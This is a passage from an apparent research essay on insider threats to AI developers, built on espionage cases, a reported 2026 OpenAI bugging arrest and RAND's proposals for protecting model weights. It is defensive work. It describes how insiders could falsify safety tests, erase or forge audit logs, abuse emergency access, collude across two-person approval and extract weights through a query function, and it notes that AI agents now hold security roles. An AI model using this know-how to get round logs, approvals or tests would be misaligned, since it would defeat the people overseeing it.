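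Researchers have good reasons to talk across teams, since a method that speeds up one model may help with another, and hearing about a failed experiment can save a colleague months of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless make dividing information into compartments the main principle for protecting insights, with stricter divisions against more capable attackers. They acknowledge that the strongest measures could restrict researchers' travel and communication and might need government help. A developer could reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its methods if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights.

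The Google case shows that an employee can steal an AI developer's secrets without holding a security job. In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges alleging that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, moved confidential material from the company's network to his personal account while secretly working with AI companies based in China.

Ordinary employees may also have access to valuable information about customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges that two employees passed private information about Twitter users to representatives of Saudi Arabia. Companies that run chatbots may hold even more revealing information, because people discuss their health, work and politics with the chatbots.

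An AI developer that lets all its researchers read one another's work gives a spy less reason to seek a security job. But a spy who wanted to change permissions, erase a log or falsify a test would still need a post that allowed it or a colleague's help.

### How a foreign service might find help inside

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and grouped five of them under human intelligence. An attacker could bribe or persuade an employee, threaten one, or train an agent who then applies for a job. It could also gain influence over the company through an investment or partnership, or get the company's leaders to cooperate.

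A foreign intelligence service can train agents before deciding which developer they will join, because many organisations look for similar candidates. It can also approach existing employees. RAND warned that recruiters can pose as someone else and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs, such as a wish for more openness or slower progress in AI. They can also ask for a small favour, then threaten to reveal it unless the employee does more.

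These approaches would suit different roles. An evaluator who thought the company was reckless might exaggerate a danger to delay a release, believing this served the public. An administrator in debt might accept money to change a permission without asking what it was for.

RAND cited Montes and Hanssen as examples of insiders who cooperated with a foreign service, but neither case shows how often AI staff might agree to help. Expert opinion is somewhat more direct evidence. The people RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and participants in the 2026 study thought human intelligence methods were highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker. However, both groups were judging what could happen and did not count actual recruitments.

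### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. They accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television.

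The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. According to the criminal complaint, he also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder in another room.

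Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

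On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed* (Compton, 2026). Reports differ on why. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* said the judge had cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese account based on CNBC's reporting, said the judge saw no imminent risk that he would flee. It also quoted the defence as saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming their investigation was over.

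Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes Alfozan as an engineer on the product team, so he does not appear to have held a security post. If the allegations are true, he tried to listen to conversations that his job did not give him access to. Executives might discuss training methods, release plans or worrying test results before most staff know about them, and a recorder could capture this without triggering any control on the model weights. The alleged behaviour was also hard to explain as part of his work, whereas a technician who maintained the televisions would have an innocent reason to look behind one.

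### AI agents in security roles

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now write code and review work inside developers, so some may hold the powers in the table. OpenAI told ABC News that it had used its own models to understand the recorder and where it came from, and identify the employee it believes planted it. It did not explain how much the models contributed beyond the camera footage. An agent that reviews code or reads alerts needs some of the same access as a person doing that job, and anyone who can change its instructions may be able to influence every decision it makes. Approvals from two agents may not be independent, because copies of the same model may miss the same problem. An agent has no debts or foreign relatives for a vetting officer to check, but a developer can test it on thousands of invented cases before giving it access, which would be impractical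 with an employee.

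## How far the comparison with spy agencies carries

The argument from Ames and Hanssen to AI developers runs roughly as follows:

1. Security posts gave Ames and Hanssen a decisive advantage as spies.
2. AI developers have similar posts.
3. Similar adversaries want what the people in those posts guard.
4. So AI developers run a similar risk of betrayal by their own security staff.

The conclusion does not follow even if the three premises are true. The risk depends on how often security staff betray their employer as well as on how much harm they can do, and none of the premises addresses how often they do it. The cases of Ames, Hanssen and Montes can help explain how betrayal happens, but they cannot show how common it is, because people study them for the damage the three did.

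### What known American spies did for a living

The best public data come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office that keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, published its first results, on 117 people. By the time of Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, the count had reached 209. Herbig grouped them by when they began spying and by the field they worked in:

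| Field | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and intelligence | 25 | 23 | 12 | 60 (29%) |
| Scientific and professional | 18 | 12 | 18 | 48 (23%) |
| General and technical | 10 | 22 | 11 | 43 (21%) |
| Support and administration | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 (15%) |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 (13%) |

Most known spies worked outside communications and intelligence. The miscellaneous group includes a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk. But the table does not list counterintelligence or security staff separately. Its top category, communications and intelligence, is broad enough to cover a Navy radio operator, an analyst like Montes and a counterintelligence officer like Ames.

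Even a separate line would not show how common spying was in these jobs without the number of loyal people who held them. Suppose ten of the 209 spies had worked in counterintelligence. If counterintelligence made up 1% of all the jobs these spies might have held, people working in it would be about five times as likely as everyone else to become known spies. If it made up 10%, they would be less than half as likely.

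### The spies missing from the count

Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, warned that their database left out spies whose cases remain classified, some whom the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and all who have not been identified. These gaps matter most for security staff, because their posts might help them stay out of the database.

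In the example above, ten of the 209 known spies, or about 5%, worked in counterintelligence. If the authorities had caught half of all ordinary spies but only a tenth of those in counterintelligence, the true totals would be 398 and 100, and counterintelligence staff would make up a fifth of all spies. The known cases could also overstate counterintelligence's share, since agencies may look harder for traitors in their most sensitive offices. Nobody can tell from the known cases which effect is larger.

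Changes in policy also distort the count. The number of publicly known cases tripled in the 1980s, and Herbig and Wiskoff attributed part of the rise to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute.

Herbig called it "heartening" that long spying careers had become rarer. Among spies who began before 1980, 37% lasted five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. But the data stop in 2015, so nobody who started after 2010 could have reached five years, and anyone still spying undetected was not counted. Recent spying careers will therefore look short until the authorities catch the spies who have lasted longer.

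The case of Marta Velazquez shows how long that can take. Cuba recruited Velazquez, a government lawyer, in 1983, and she then recruited Montes. The FBI learned about Velazquez only when it questioned Montes in 2002, and prosecutors made the charges public in 2013.

### A rough rate

The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that from 1990 to 2019 the annual chance that a native-born American committed an espionage crime and was identified was about 1 in 13.1 million. Most Americans have no secrets to sell, so people with access to secrets are a better comparison.

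According to Herbig and Wiskoff, about two Americans a year began spying in the 1990s and were later caught, and the Defense Department had 2.1 million security clearances in force in 2000. That is about one known spy per million clearances a year, or 1 in 42,000 over a 25-year career. The calculation is crude, because some of the spies had no clearance and other agencies issue clearances too. The assumed figure for the made-up agency with twenty compartments was far higher, at 1 in 1,000. That would fit the known cases only if the authorities caught and named about one spy in 42.

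Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, used an even higher figure in a podcast by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He argued that no chief executive of an AI developer knows 50 employees well enough to be 98% sure that each would not steal the weights. He calculated that if 50 people could copy the weights, and each was 98% certain not to steal them, the chance of a leak would still be almost two-thirds.

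The result depends almost entirely on the figure for each person:

| Chance that each person would steal | Chance that at least one of 50 would |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (Nevo's example) | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the made-up agency) | 5% |
| 1 in 42,000 (known spies per clearance) | 0.1% |

Nevo's 2% reflects how little a manager can know about an employee, not the number of thieves. The lowest figure is probably too low for an AI developer, since many people with clearances handle nothing that a foreign service would pay much for, while the 50 people who can copy a leading model would be obvious targets. Any single number a developer plans for is a guess, because the true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range.

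### Whether the posts were decisive

Herbig and Wiskoff also listed the most "successful" spies, judged by how long they lasted and the public impression of the damage they did. The list includes Ames and Hanssen, and it spans every clearance level as well as people with no clearance. John Walker, a Navy radio operator who worked with codes, spied for about 20 years. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a translator at the CIA, spied for China from 1952 until his arrest in 1985. Andrew Lee had no clearance and acted as courier for a friend who worked in a defence contractor's vault.

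Walker, Chin and Lee, like Montes, did not need a security post to spy. But wide access does let one person do far more harm in a single act, as Ames did in June 1985, so a weaker form of the first premise still holds. Hanssen's case supports it less well, because he found some of the FBI's best sources in an open file room.

Much of what helped both men was neglect. In 1976 Ames left a briefcase of classified papers about a Soviet source on a New York subway train. The FBI got it back within hours from a Polish émigré who had found it, and Ames apparently received only a verbal reprimand, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background once in 25 years. The inspector general called the defects in the bureau's security "the product of decades of neglect", as quoted in Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*.

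A modern technology company may already avoid some of these failures, because it can record who opens a file and block ordinary staff from copying it. The FBI of the 1980s could hardly have done that with paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already take the measures in their two lowest levels of protection, though they did not audit any company. If they are right, the failures that protected Hanssen are a poor guide to how a disloyal engineer would fare today.

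But an organisation can neglect insider threats even after a disaster, or despite having good technology. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reported a Justice Department finding that the FBI had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its own staff. Trenchant's secure network did not stop Peter Williams from copying the company's tools.

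Trusting one's colleagues can lead to the same neglect. In a 2014 guide that Herbig summarises, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn that organisations with carefully chosen, loyal staff tend to assume that traitors work elsewhere. Their example is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, whose trusted bodyguards killed her in 1984. AI developers that hire people for their belief in the company's mission could easily make the same assumption.

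### Other ways to get the same thing

Foreign states have good reason to want a leading model. Nevo cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would avoid nearly all of the training cost.

The adversaries only partly overlap with those in the older cases. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) named Russia, Cuba and China as the most aggressive collectors of American national security secrets. But among cases of stealing companies' trade secrets that led to charges after a 1996 law, 85% involved spies from Asian countries, most often China. Charges partly reflect where investigators look, so the true share may be lower.

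A state that wants to steal a model may not need a mole, because it may be able to break into the developer's computers from abroad. Nevo described the software used to build AI models as "shockingly insecure". He also recalled the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a routine software update. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers went unnoticed for an estimated 14 months. Herbig wrote that theft by hacking was "threatening to make spies obsolete".

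In the 1980s the KGB could not hack into the CIA's paper files, so it depended more on people like Ames. An AI developer with weak computer defences should probably worry about hackers before moles. As it strengthens those defences, an insider becomes relatively more useful to the attacker, especially one who can weaken them.

### The size of what a thief must take

The largest difference in the developer's favour is the size of what is stolen. A source's name takes about 20 bytes to store, while a large model might take a terabyte, 50 billion times as much. Ames could have betrayed a man by saying his name over lunch, but a thief who wants the weights has to move a file, and the developer can slow the transfer or raise an alarm while it is under way.

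It helps only while the limits on copying stay in place and the thief has to use a route the developer controls. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Training methods have no such protection, and someone who has left the job can still pass them on. Ronald Pelton had already left the NSA when he described some of its most sensitive projects to the KGB. He was one of ten people in Herbig's database who had no clearance when they began spying and relied on what they remembered.

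### A loss that nobody sees

Ames stayed free for eight years after the CIA realised that Edward Lee Howard could not have caused all its losses. The agency had unusually good clues, since it knew roughly when the betrayal had happened and which cases to compare.

It had those clues because the KGB suddenly arrested the people Ames had named. American spy catchers had not expected this, because they assumed that a service with an agent inside the CIA would never draw attention to him that way. Ames's handlers told him they believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

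If a state stole model weights, the developer would still have its copy, and no source would disappear. Investigators might not know a theft had happened, let alone when, so they could not start listing who had access at the time. For the same reason, the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025 is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

A criminal who sold or published a stolen model would risk exposing the theft. Trenchant learned of its leak because a foreign broker turned out to have its code. A developer's logs could also reveal the copying, whereas the CIA had no record of which names Ames remembered. But Ames could not have hidden the arrests of the people he named, while someone who controls the logs can hide a theft completely if the logs are the only evidence of it.

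### One theft may be enough

The length of a spy's career matters less when the target is a single file. A check that catches 30% of disloyal employees each year would very probably catch someone who spied for nine years, as Ames did, but it would have only about a 3% chance of catching a thief who needed one month to prepare, copy the weights and leave. Slow checks, such as a background review every few years, offer little protection against a single theft.

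Even Ames did much of his worst damage at one meeting, two months after he first approached the KGB. But he went on to give Moscow new cases and years of warnings, whereas a stolen model would not update itself. Nevo accepted that a stolen model would fall behind newer ones, but he worried most about somebody using a model to do something terrible, and a better model at the company that built it would not prevent that.

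### Vetting, legal powers and turnover

Government agencies have tools that companies lack. CIA investigators obtained Ames's bank records, which an employer cannot normally demand, and US law bars most private employers from giving routine polygraph tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards only in their two highest levels of protection.

The old cases suggest this handicap is smaller than it looks. The FBI's first check on Hanssen gave no sign that he was likely to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who were screened again while they were spying and kept their clearances. About 80% of known spies had shown some behaviour or condition that the vetting rules treat as a concern, but so had many loyal people, so these signs alone cannot identify a spy. Financial checks may also have become less useful, since money was a motive for only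 28% of the spies in Herbig's most recent group, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s.

Fast hiring and frequent departures could matter more. Suppose two organisations each have 50 posts with access to the model weights, and people stay in them for an average of 25 years at the first organisation and two and a half years at the second. Over a decade, about 70 people would hold those posts at the first and about 250 at the second. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one is willing is about 7% at the first organisation and 22% at the second.

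This assumes that a person's willingness to steal is fixed when they are hired. Ames had worked full-time at the CIA for 23 years when he first sold secrets. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, very few people apply for access intending to spy. If loyalty mostly declines over time, short stays reduce the risk from each employee and offset part of the increase.

Herbig cites evidence that insiders often steal or do damage as they leave. One engineer, unhappy with the terms of his retirement from Lockheed in 1989, took classified Navy documents and later tried to sell them for $100,000. A CIA officer who joined the KGB would have been a traitor, but an AI researcher can lawfully join a competitor and take years of experience along. Even an honest researcher may find it hard to say where general skill ends and the old employer's secrets begin.

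### Weights, methods and tests

The lesson about wide access applies less to the theft of model weights than it did to spying at the CIA. Ames became more dangerous with every case he could read, but most of a developer's value may lie in its newest model, which someone could steal with access to that one file. An insider's knowledge of the security checks and control over them still matter, because he has to get past them only once. Methods for tracing a mole through the losses he causes hardly help if the developer cannot detect a loss.

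Leaks of methods resemble traditional spying much more closely. A foreign service would want a source who stayed for years and reported each improvement, as Montes did for Cuba, and that source would more likely be a well-connected researcher than a security officer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights work almost at once. But one good method can improve every later model the recipient builds. The need-to-know rule therefore carries over well, although it hinders a research company more than it hindered the CIA, because researchers need to talk across teams.

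The spy cases offer the least evidence about tampering with tests. PERSEREC counts people who passed information or tried to, so it gives no rate for sabotage. A foreign state also has a less obvious reason to falsify a safety test than to steal a model. But a security post would probably help a saboteur more than a thief, because only someone involved in testing can easily falsify a result and explain away anything odd. Long service would matter here too, because a false result has to go unnoticed each time a colleague repeats the test.

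## Safeguards that do not rely on one trusted person

An administrator who controls permissions, logs and the limits on outgoing data can steal a model without help and erase the evidence. A developer can reduce this danger by dividing these powers among several people, or by building some of the rules into hardware that no employee can easily change. A thief then needs an accomplice, a careless colleague or a way around the hardware.

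Most of these measures are older than frontier AI. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices, based on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of more than 3,000 insider cases. The practices include close control of privileged users, separation of duties and control over changes to systems. But the collection covers only insiders whom a court convicted or held liable, so it cannot show how often these practices stop an insider.

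### Fewer people, for less time

Standing access is permission that stays open even when nobody is using it. A developer can reduce it by listing everyone who has it, checking who has used it recently and withdrawing it from the rest. Some who lose it will still need to work with the model, so they need more limited access. RAND suggested giving researchers who retrain a model one function that runs the model on their input and returns the result, and another that passes corrections back through the model. They could then adjust the model without opening the file that holds the weights.

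A badly designed function would defeat the purpose, even if it looked harmless. For example, if a function returned a single weight on request, a short program could call it repeatedly until it had copied the whole model.

Access can also expire automatically. An employee gives a reason, and the system grants access to the weights for a few hours. RAND recommended that nobody have permanent access and that staff renew their permissions periodically.

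Hanssen kept his access to computer systems after he changed jobs. After his arrest, the attorney general appointed the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs. According to its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), Hanssen returned to his former units, logged on to their systems and looked up secrets such as the identities of foreign agents. Before he approached the GRU officer in 1993, he went to his old section and produced a summary of double-agent cases there. If his access had ended with each job, he would have needed a colleague's login to do this.

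Time limits on access are less effective against people whose current job requires it. An administrator who works on the weights for four hours a week has access 2.4% of the time. An outsider who stole his password would therefore usually be locked out, but the administrator only has to wait for his next session.

### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, one employee asks to do something sensitive and the system holds the request until a second qualified person reads it and approves or refuses. If the request is approved, the system carries out exactly what was approved and records both names. RAND recommended this for changes to security-related code. It also recommended that several people approve each copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Anthropic's two-party rule for its weights works on the same principle.

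The protection from requiring a second administrator's approval depends heavily on whether that person reads the request. Suppose 1 administrator in 500 is disloyal. If administrators can act alone, 1 in 500 is a potential thief. If a second administrator must approve every request and always reads it, a theft succeeds only when both are disloyal, which is true of 1 pair in 250,000.

Now suppose the second administrator approves 90% of requests unread. A theft succeeds if the first administrator is disloyal and the second either does not read the request or is disloyal too:

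1/500 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/500) = 0.0018, or about 1 in 555

That is hardly better than having no rule. Other reading habits give these results:

| Requests approved unread | Chance that a pair would let a theft through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 555 |
| All | 1 in 500 |

An approver who leaves only one request in a hundred unread makes a successful theft six times as likely as one who reads them all.

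Approvers often skip reading requests because there are too many. If a team makes 200 requests a week and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the reading takes 33 hours, which is most of a full-time job. If the developer requires approval only for the 20 most dangerous requests, the reading takes a little over three hours. Managers can also plant an obviously improper request to find out who isn't reading. One such test would catch an approver who approves 90% of requests unread about nine times in ten.

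The calculation also assumes the two people are independent. If the requester can choose among 19 colleagues, there is a 3.7% chance that at least one is disloyal. A foreign service that had recruited both the requester and that colleague could tell them to work together, which would raise the chance of a successful theft from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 13,400, even if everyone read every request. The system should therefore pick the approver at random. The catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

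A careful reviewer can still miss a harmful change that looks like routine maintenance. RAND recommended that developers facing capable states wait at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and deploying it. The delay was meant mainly to stop an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. It would also give a third employee time to notice a change that two disloyal colleagues had agreed on.

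### When more guards make things worse

Even if two people are safer than one, adding more may not make a developer safer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that extra guards can make a site less secure, because each new guard is another potential traitor and guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully.

Adding a person increases the danger if that person can do harm alone. If ten guards can each open a vault alone and 1 guard in 500 is disloyal, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is 2%, and with twenty guards it is 3.9%. A new guard who can only refuse entry does not give a thief another way in. At an AI developer, though, approvers usually have to see what they are approving. Someone who reviews changes to the security code learns how the defences work, and could sell that knowledge without approving anything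 improper.

Sagan's point about relying on others applies even if everyone is loyal. A single approver who knows that nobody else will look might read 90% of requests. If the company adds two more approvers, each of the three might read only 40%, trusting the others to catch anything bad. If they choose what to read independently, the chance that at least one of them reads a given request is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%, which is lower than with one approver. If each read 60% instead, the chance would be 94%. A developer can tell whether extra approvers help only by measuring how much people read.

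RAND nevertheless wanted more layers of defence against stronger attackers: two against insiders and organised criminals, four against most state operations, and eight against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It partly met Sagan's objection by requiring each layer to hold even if all the others failed. Testers would attack each layer separately and treat a breach of any one as a failure of the whole system, so no team could excuse a weak layer by pointing to a strong one. But eight layers need more staff than two, and if the same administrators maintain them all, one disloyal administrator may be able to weaken all eight.

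### Who keeps the logs

Two-person authorisation controls an action before it happens. An audit log helps afterwards, but only if the people it covers cannot change it. The NIST catalogue therefore says staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

In practice, each server sends its log entries directly to a separate system that another team runs. The server's administrators can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. RAND recommended such a store even for developers facing only ordinary professional hackers. Against states, it recommended hardware protection with a data diode, a one-way link that carries entries to an isolated network, so no command can come back to change them.

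A diode protects a log entry only after it has been sent. An administrator who controls the server may be able to stop it from recording an action, or make it record a false entry. The log team can guard against missing entries by having every server send a regular signal and investigating whenever a signal stops. False entries are harder to detect, although a second record from the network equipment might contradict them.

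Separation of duties also fails if both teams answer to the same disloyal manager. A separate log keeper at Trenchant would have helped little if that person had reported to Peter Williams, as the leak investigator did.

The same methods can protect safety tests from tampering. Raw results can go to the separate log before the evaluator can edit them. RAND also recommended keeping a read-only reference copy of the software that guards the weights and frequently comparing it with the version in use. It noted that developers could use this method to protect the integrity of their systems more broadly. If a developer kept a reference copy of its tests, the comparison would show whether an evaluator had quietly removed the alarming cases. But it would not expose a test that the evaluator had designed weakly from the start, because the reference copy would contain the same weakness.

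### The FBI's case system after Hanssen

The FBI's Automated Case Support system had access restrictions and an audit log, but Hanssen still got the information he wanted from it. Agents could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the office that had opened it. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs thought these restrictions worked when staff used them properly. For some kinds of case, the system hid the case's existence from other users and alerted the agent in charge if somebody tried to view it.

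Hanssen seems to have read the files without hacking into any of them. As a headquarters supervisor, he could open cases that field offices had restricted to their own staff. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, but many employees did not understand the settings or know that they existed. When he could not open a document, he read its summary, which employees often left unrestricted. He found these summaries "very revealing". Agents also filed copies of restricted documents in administrative files that anyone could read.

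Many agents already distrusted the system. In 1995, before the FBI introduced it, the New York office gave an MIT intern an ordinary user's access and asked the intern to look for weaknesses. The intern got into several restricted files in an afternoon. The office then generally refused to upload certain national security information, and other staff built separate databases that the bureau's security staff did not supervise. An AI developer could have the same problem if its researchers find the official system unsafe or too slow and keep copies elsewhere.

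More than two years after Hanssen's arrest, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that headquarters staff could still easily override the access restrictions. Case agents reviewed the access logs for their own cases, with no independent auditor, and received no immediate notice when somebody tried to gain access.

Asking case agents to review access made some sense, because they knew who had a good reason to open their files. But if an employee opened one file in each of 200 cases, 200 agents might each see a single odd visit and nobody would see the pattern. A disloyal case agent would also be reviewing his own activity. An independent auditor could follow one employee across all the cases, and would need to see only who had opened which file, not its contents. Hanssen's use of the summaries suggests that even the file names in such a log should reveal little.

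The inspector general recommended immediate alerts, an end to improper overrides, and a separate audit to catch employees checking whether they were under investigation. The FBI replied in July 2003 that fixing the old system would not be "a smart business decision", because it expected the first part of a replacement that December. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the bureau was building another replacement, which it expected to finish in December 2009.

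By 2007 the FBI had improved its monitoring of the old system, although it classified the details. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General called the progress considerable but found poor training and technical weaknesses. Route Fifty's *Audit* (2007) reported that congressional auditors had found weaknesses that made a critical FBI network more vulnerable to insiders.

Better monitoring does not help if nobody thinks to use it. On 5 November 2004, an analyst at an FBI technology centre in New Jersey noticed that her colleague Leandro Aragoncillo had searched the case system for "Philippines" and "corruption". She knew that his group worked on terrorism and that he had just visited relatives in the Philippines. She told the centre's security officer the same day, mentioning that people were more cautious since the Hanssen case. The officer doubted there was a problem, because anyone passing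 could see Aragoncillo's screen. The officer told the inspector general that he never considered checking the audit log.

Four months later the same officer helped report Aragoncillo's involvement in an immigration case, but did not connect it with the earlier warning. Aragoncillo continued his improper searches. According to the criminal complaint, he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines over three and a half months and sent them to current and former officials there. He was arrested in September 2005 and later received a ten-year sentence. Hanssen had relied on nobody reading the log unless there was an allegation, but the security officer did not read it even after receiving one about Aragoncillo.

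### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can keep model weights on machines with few outside connections and limit how much data leaves through those connections. This safeguard does not depend on anyone noticing suspicious behaviour. In one of RAND's designs, researchers can send in as much code and data as they like, but only 400 kilobytes an hour can come out. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 285 years to copy out.

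An administrator could raise a limit that exists only in software, so RAND recommended hardware limits to protect against states, such as cables that cannot carry data faster than the limit. It suggested that the data leaving through all connections combined should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights each year, although it said the right figure needed more research. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take a complete copy, or two years if a copy one-tenth of the size was good enough.

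Such a tight limit conflicts with selling access to the model. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year. A service that sent each of a million customers 1,000 words a day would send about six gigabytes a day and use up the year's allowance in under nine days. The developer could spread the work over many machines with separate limits, but a thief with access to several of them could then collect part of the model from each. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously hinder legitimate work. Anthropic uses such limits, which suggests that it considers some version practical.

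Even a looser limit makes other safeguards stronger, because the thief has to make repeated transfers. Suppose he needs 30, and a colleague has to approve each one. If approvers read only one request in ten, but always recognise the theft when they read one, he has a 90% chance of getting a single transfer through but only a 4% chance of getting all 30 through.

None of this applies to information that leaves on paper or in somebody's memory. After Hanssen, the FBI considered tagging its secret documents, but it had dropped the idea by 2007. The head of its Security Division argued that employees could carry the most sensitive information out in their heads. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General accepted that the problem was difficult, but pointed out that the bureau's new plan would not stop someone from walking out with papers as Hanssen had. An AI developer's training methods can also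 leave on paper or in an employee's memory.

### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A protected part of the chip creates an encryption key and never reveals it. It checks that a program carries an approved digital signature, decrypts the weights internally, runs the model and releases only the answer.

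RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for large-scale use. The versions then available for AI chips did not protect against tampering with the chip itself, so a technician with physical access might still have bypassed the protection.

The hardware also moves some of the trust to whoever approves the programs. An engineer who can sign programs alone can sign one that outputs the weights, and the chip will run it. Signing therefore needs two-person authorisation as well. The weights may also exist unencrypted before they reach the chip, because training may need more flexible access than the protected hardware allows. RAND suggested doing such training on a completely isolated network and letting the weights leave it only inside a protected device.

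Encrypted hardware does not stop a disloyal evaluator from reporting a false test result. It also does not stop someone with ordinary access from asking the model a large number of questions and training an imitation on the answers.

### Delay and emergency access

Each of these safeguards slows some legitimate work, and people are most tempted to remove them when the work is urgent. On 10 October 2001, less than a month after the 11 September attacks, FBI headquarters announced that it would lift many restrictions in its case system that evening. Agents following leads had complained that they could not open restricted cases. Nineteen categories of case, including international terrorism and hostage-taking, lost their automatic protection. Agents had less than a day to ask an assistant director to keep a particular case restricted.

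The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs accepted that the decision might have been right for the investigation, but objected that senior managers had made it essentially without consulting the bureau's security staff. One result was that agents across the FBI could read material from secret intelligence wiretaps, which the law allowed them to use in criminal cases only under tight restrictions. Agents who had read the material would still know it even if the FBI restricted access again.

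The original restrictions had also caused a problem, because agents sometimes urgently needed a restricted file when nobody with access was available. A developer that limits access to a handful of people will have the same problem overnight. Keeping two approvers on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires at least nine trusted people working 40 hours each.

A developer can avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance which actions could be urgent. Shutting down a misbehaving model or disconnecting a server may be urgent, and a mistaken shutdown is usually easy to reverse, so one person could have the power to do either. Copying the weights or switching off a log is hardly ever urgent and may do permanent harm, so neither needs an emergency exception.

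For the cases in between, such as repairing a failed server that holds the weights, one person could get in alone for an hour, and the system would immediately alert a reviewer outside that person's team. Reviewing the session the next morning would be too late to prevent a theft, so the limit on outgoing data should stay in force during the emergency.

A disloyal administrator can invent an emergency whenever he needs one, so it is little protection that loyal staff rarely use the emergency route. The reviewer should check whether the fault was real and whether the person who repaired it might have caused it. If managers have to loosen a rule for longer, as the FBI did in 2001, they can set a date when the old rule returns automatically unless someone justifies extending the change.

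For the highest level of protection, RAND recommended no emergency exceptions for the weights, even if the service stopped working. If staff lost an encryption key, the data would be permanently lost because there would be no spare. Its experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity the most. RAND also wanted the security team to have a veto over decisions by product managers and executives. Giving security staff a veto is safer than letting them grant access on their own, since a disloyal security chief could use a veto to obstruct the company but not to take the weights.

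## Who should investigate the investigators

Most organisations send reports of suspicious behaviour to their security team. If the report is about a member of that team, the suspect or one of his friends may read it. Someone outside the team therefore has to be able to receive reports about its members, read the team's logs and open an inquiry without the team knowing. If the outsider has to ask the team for the logs, the request reveals the inquiry, and if the outsider needs permission to investigate, the head of security can refuse.

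### The inspector general's proposals for the FBI

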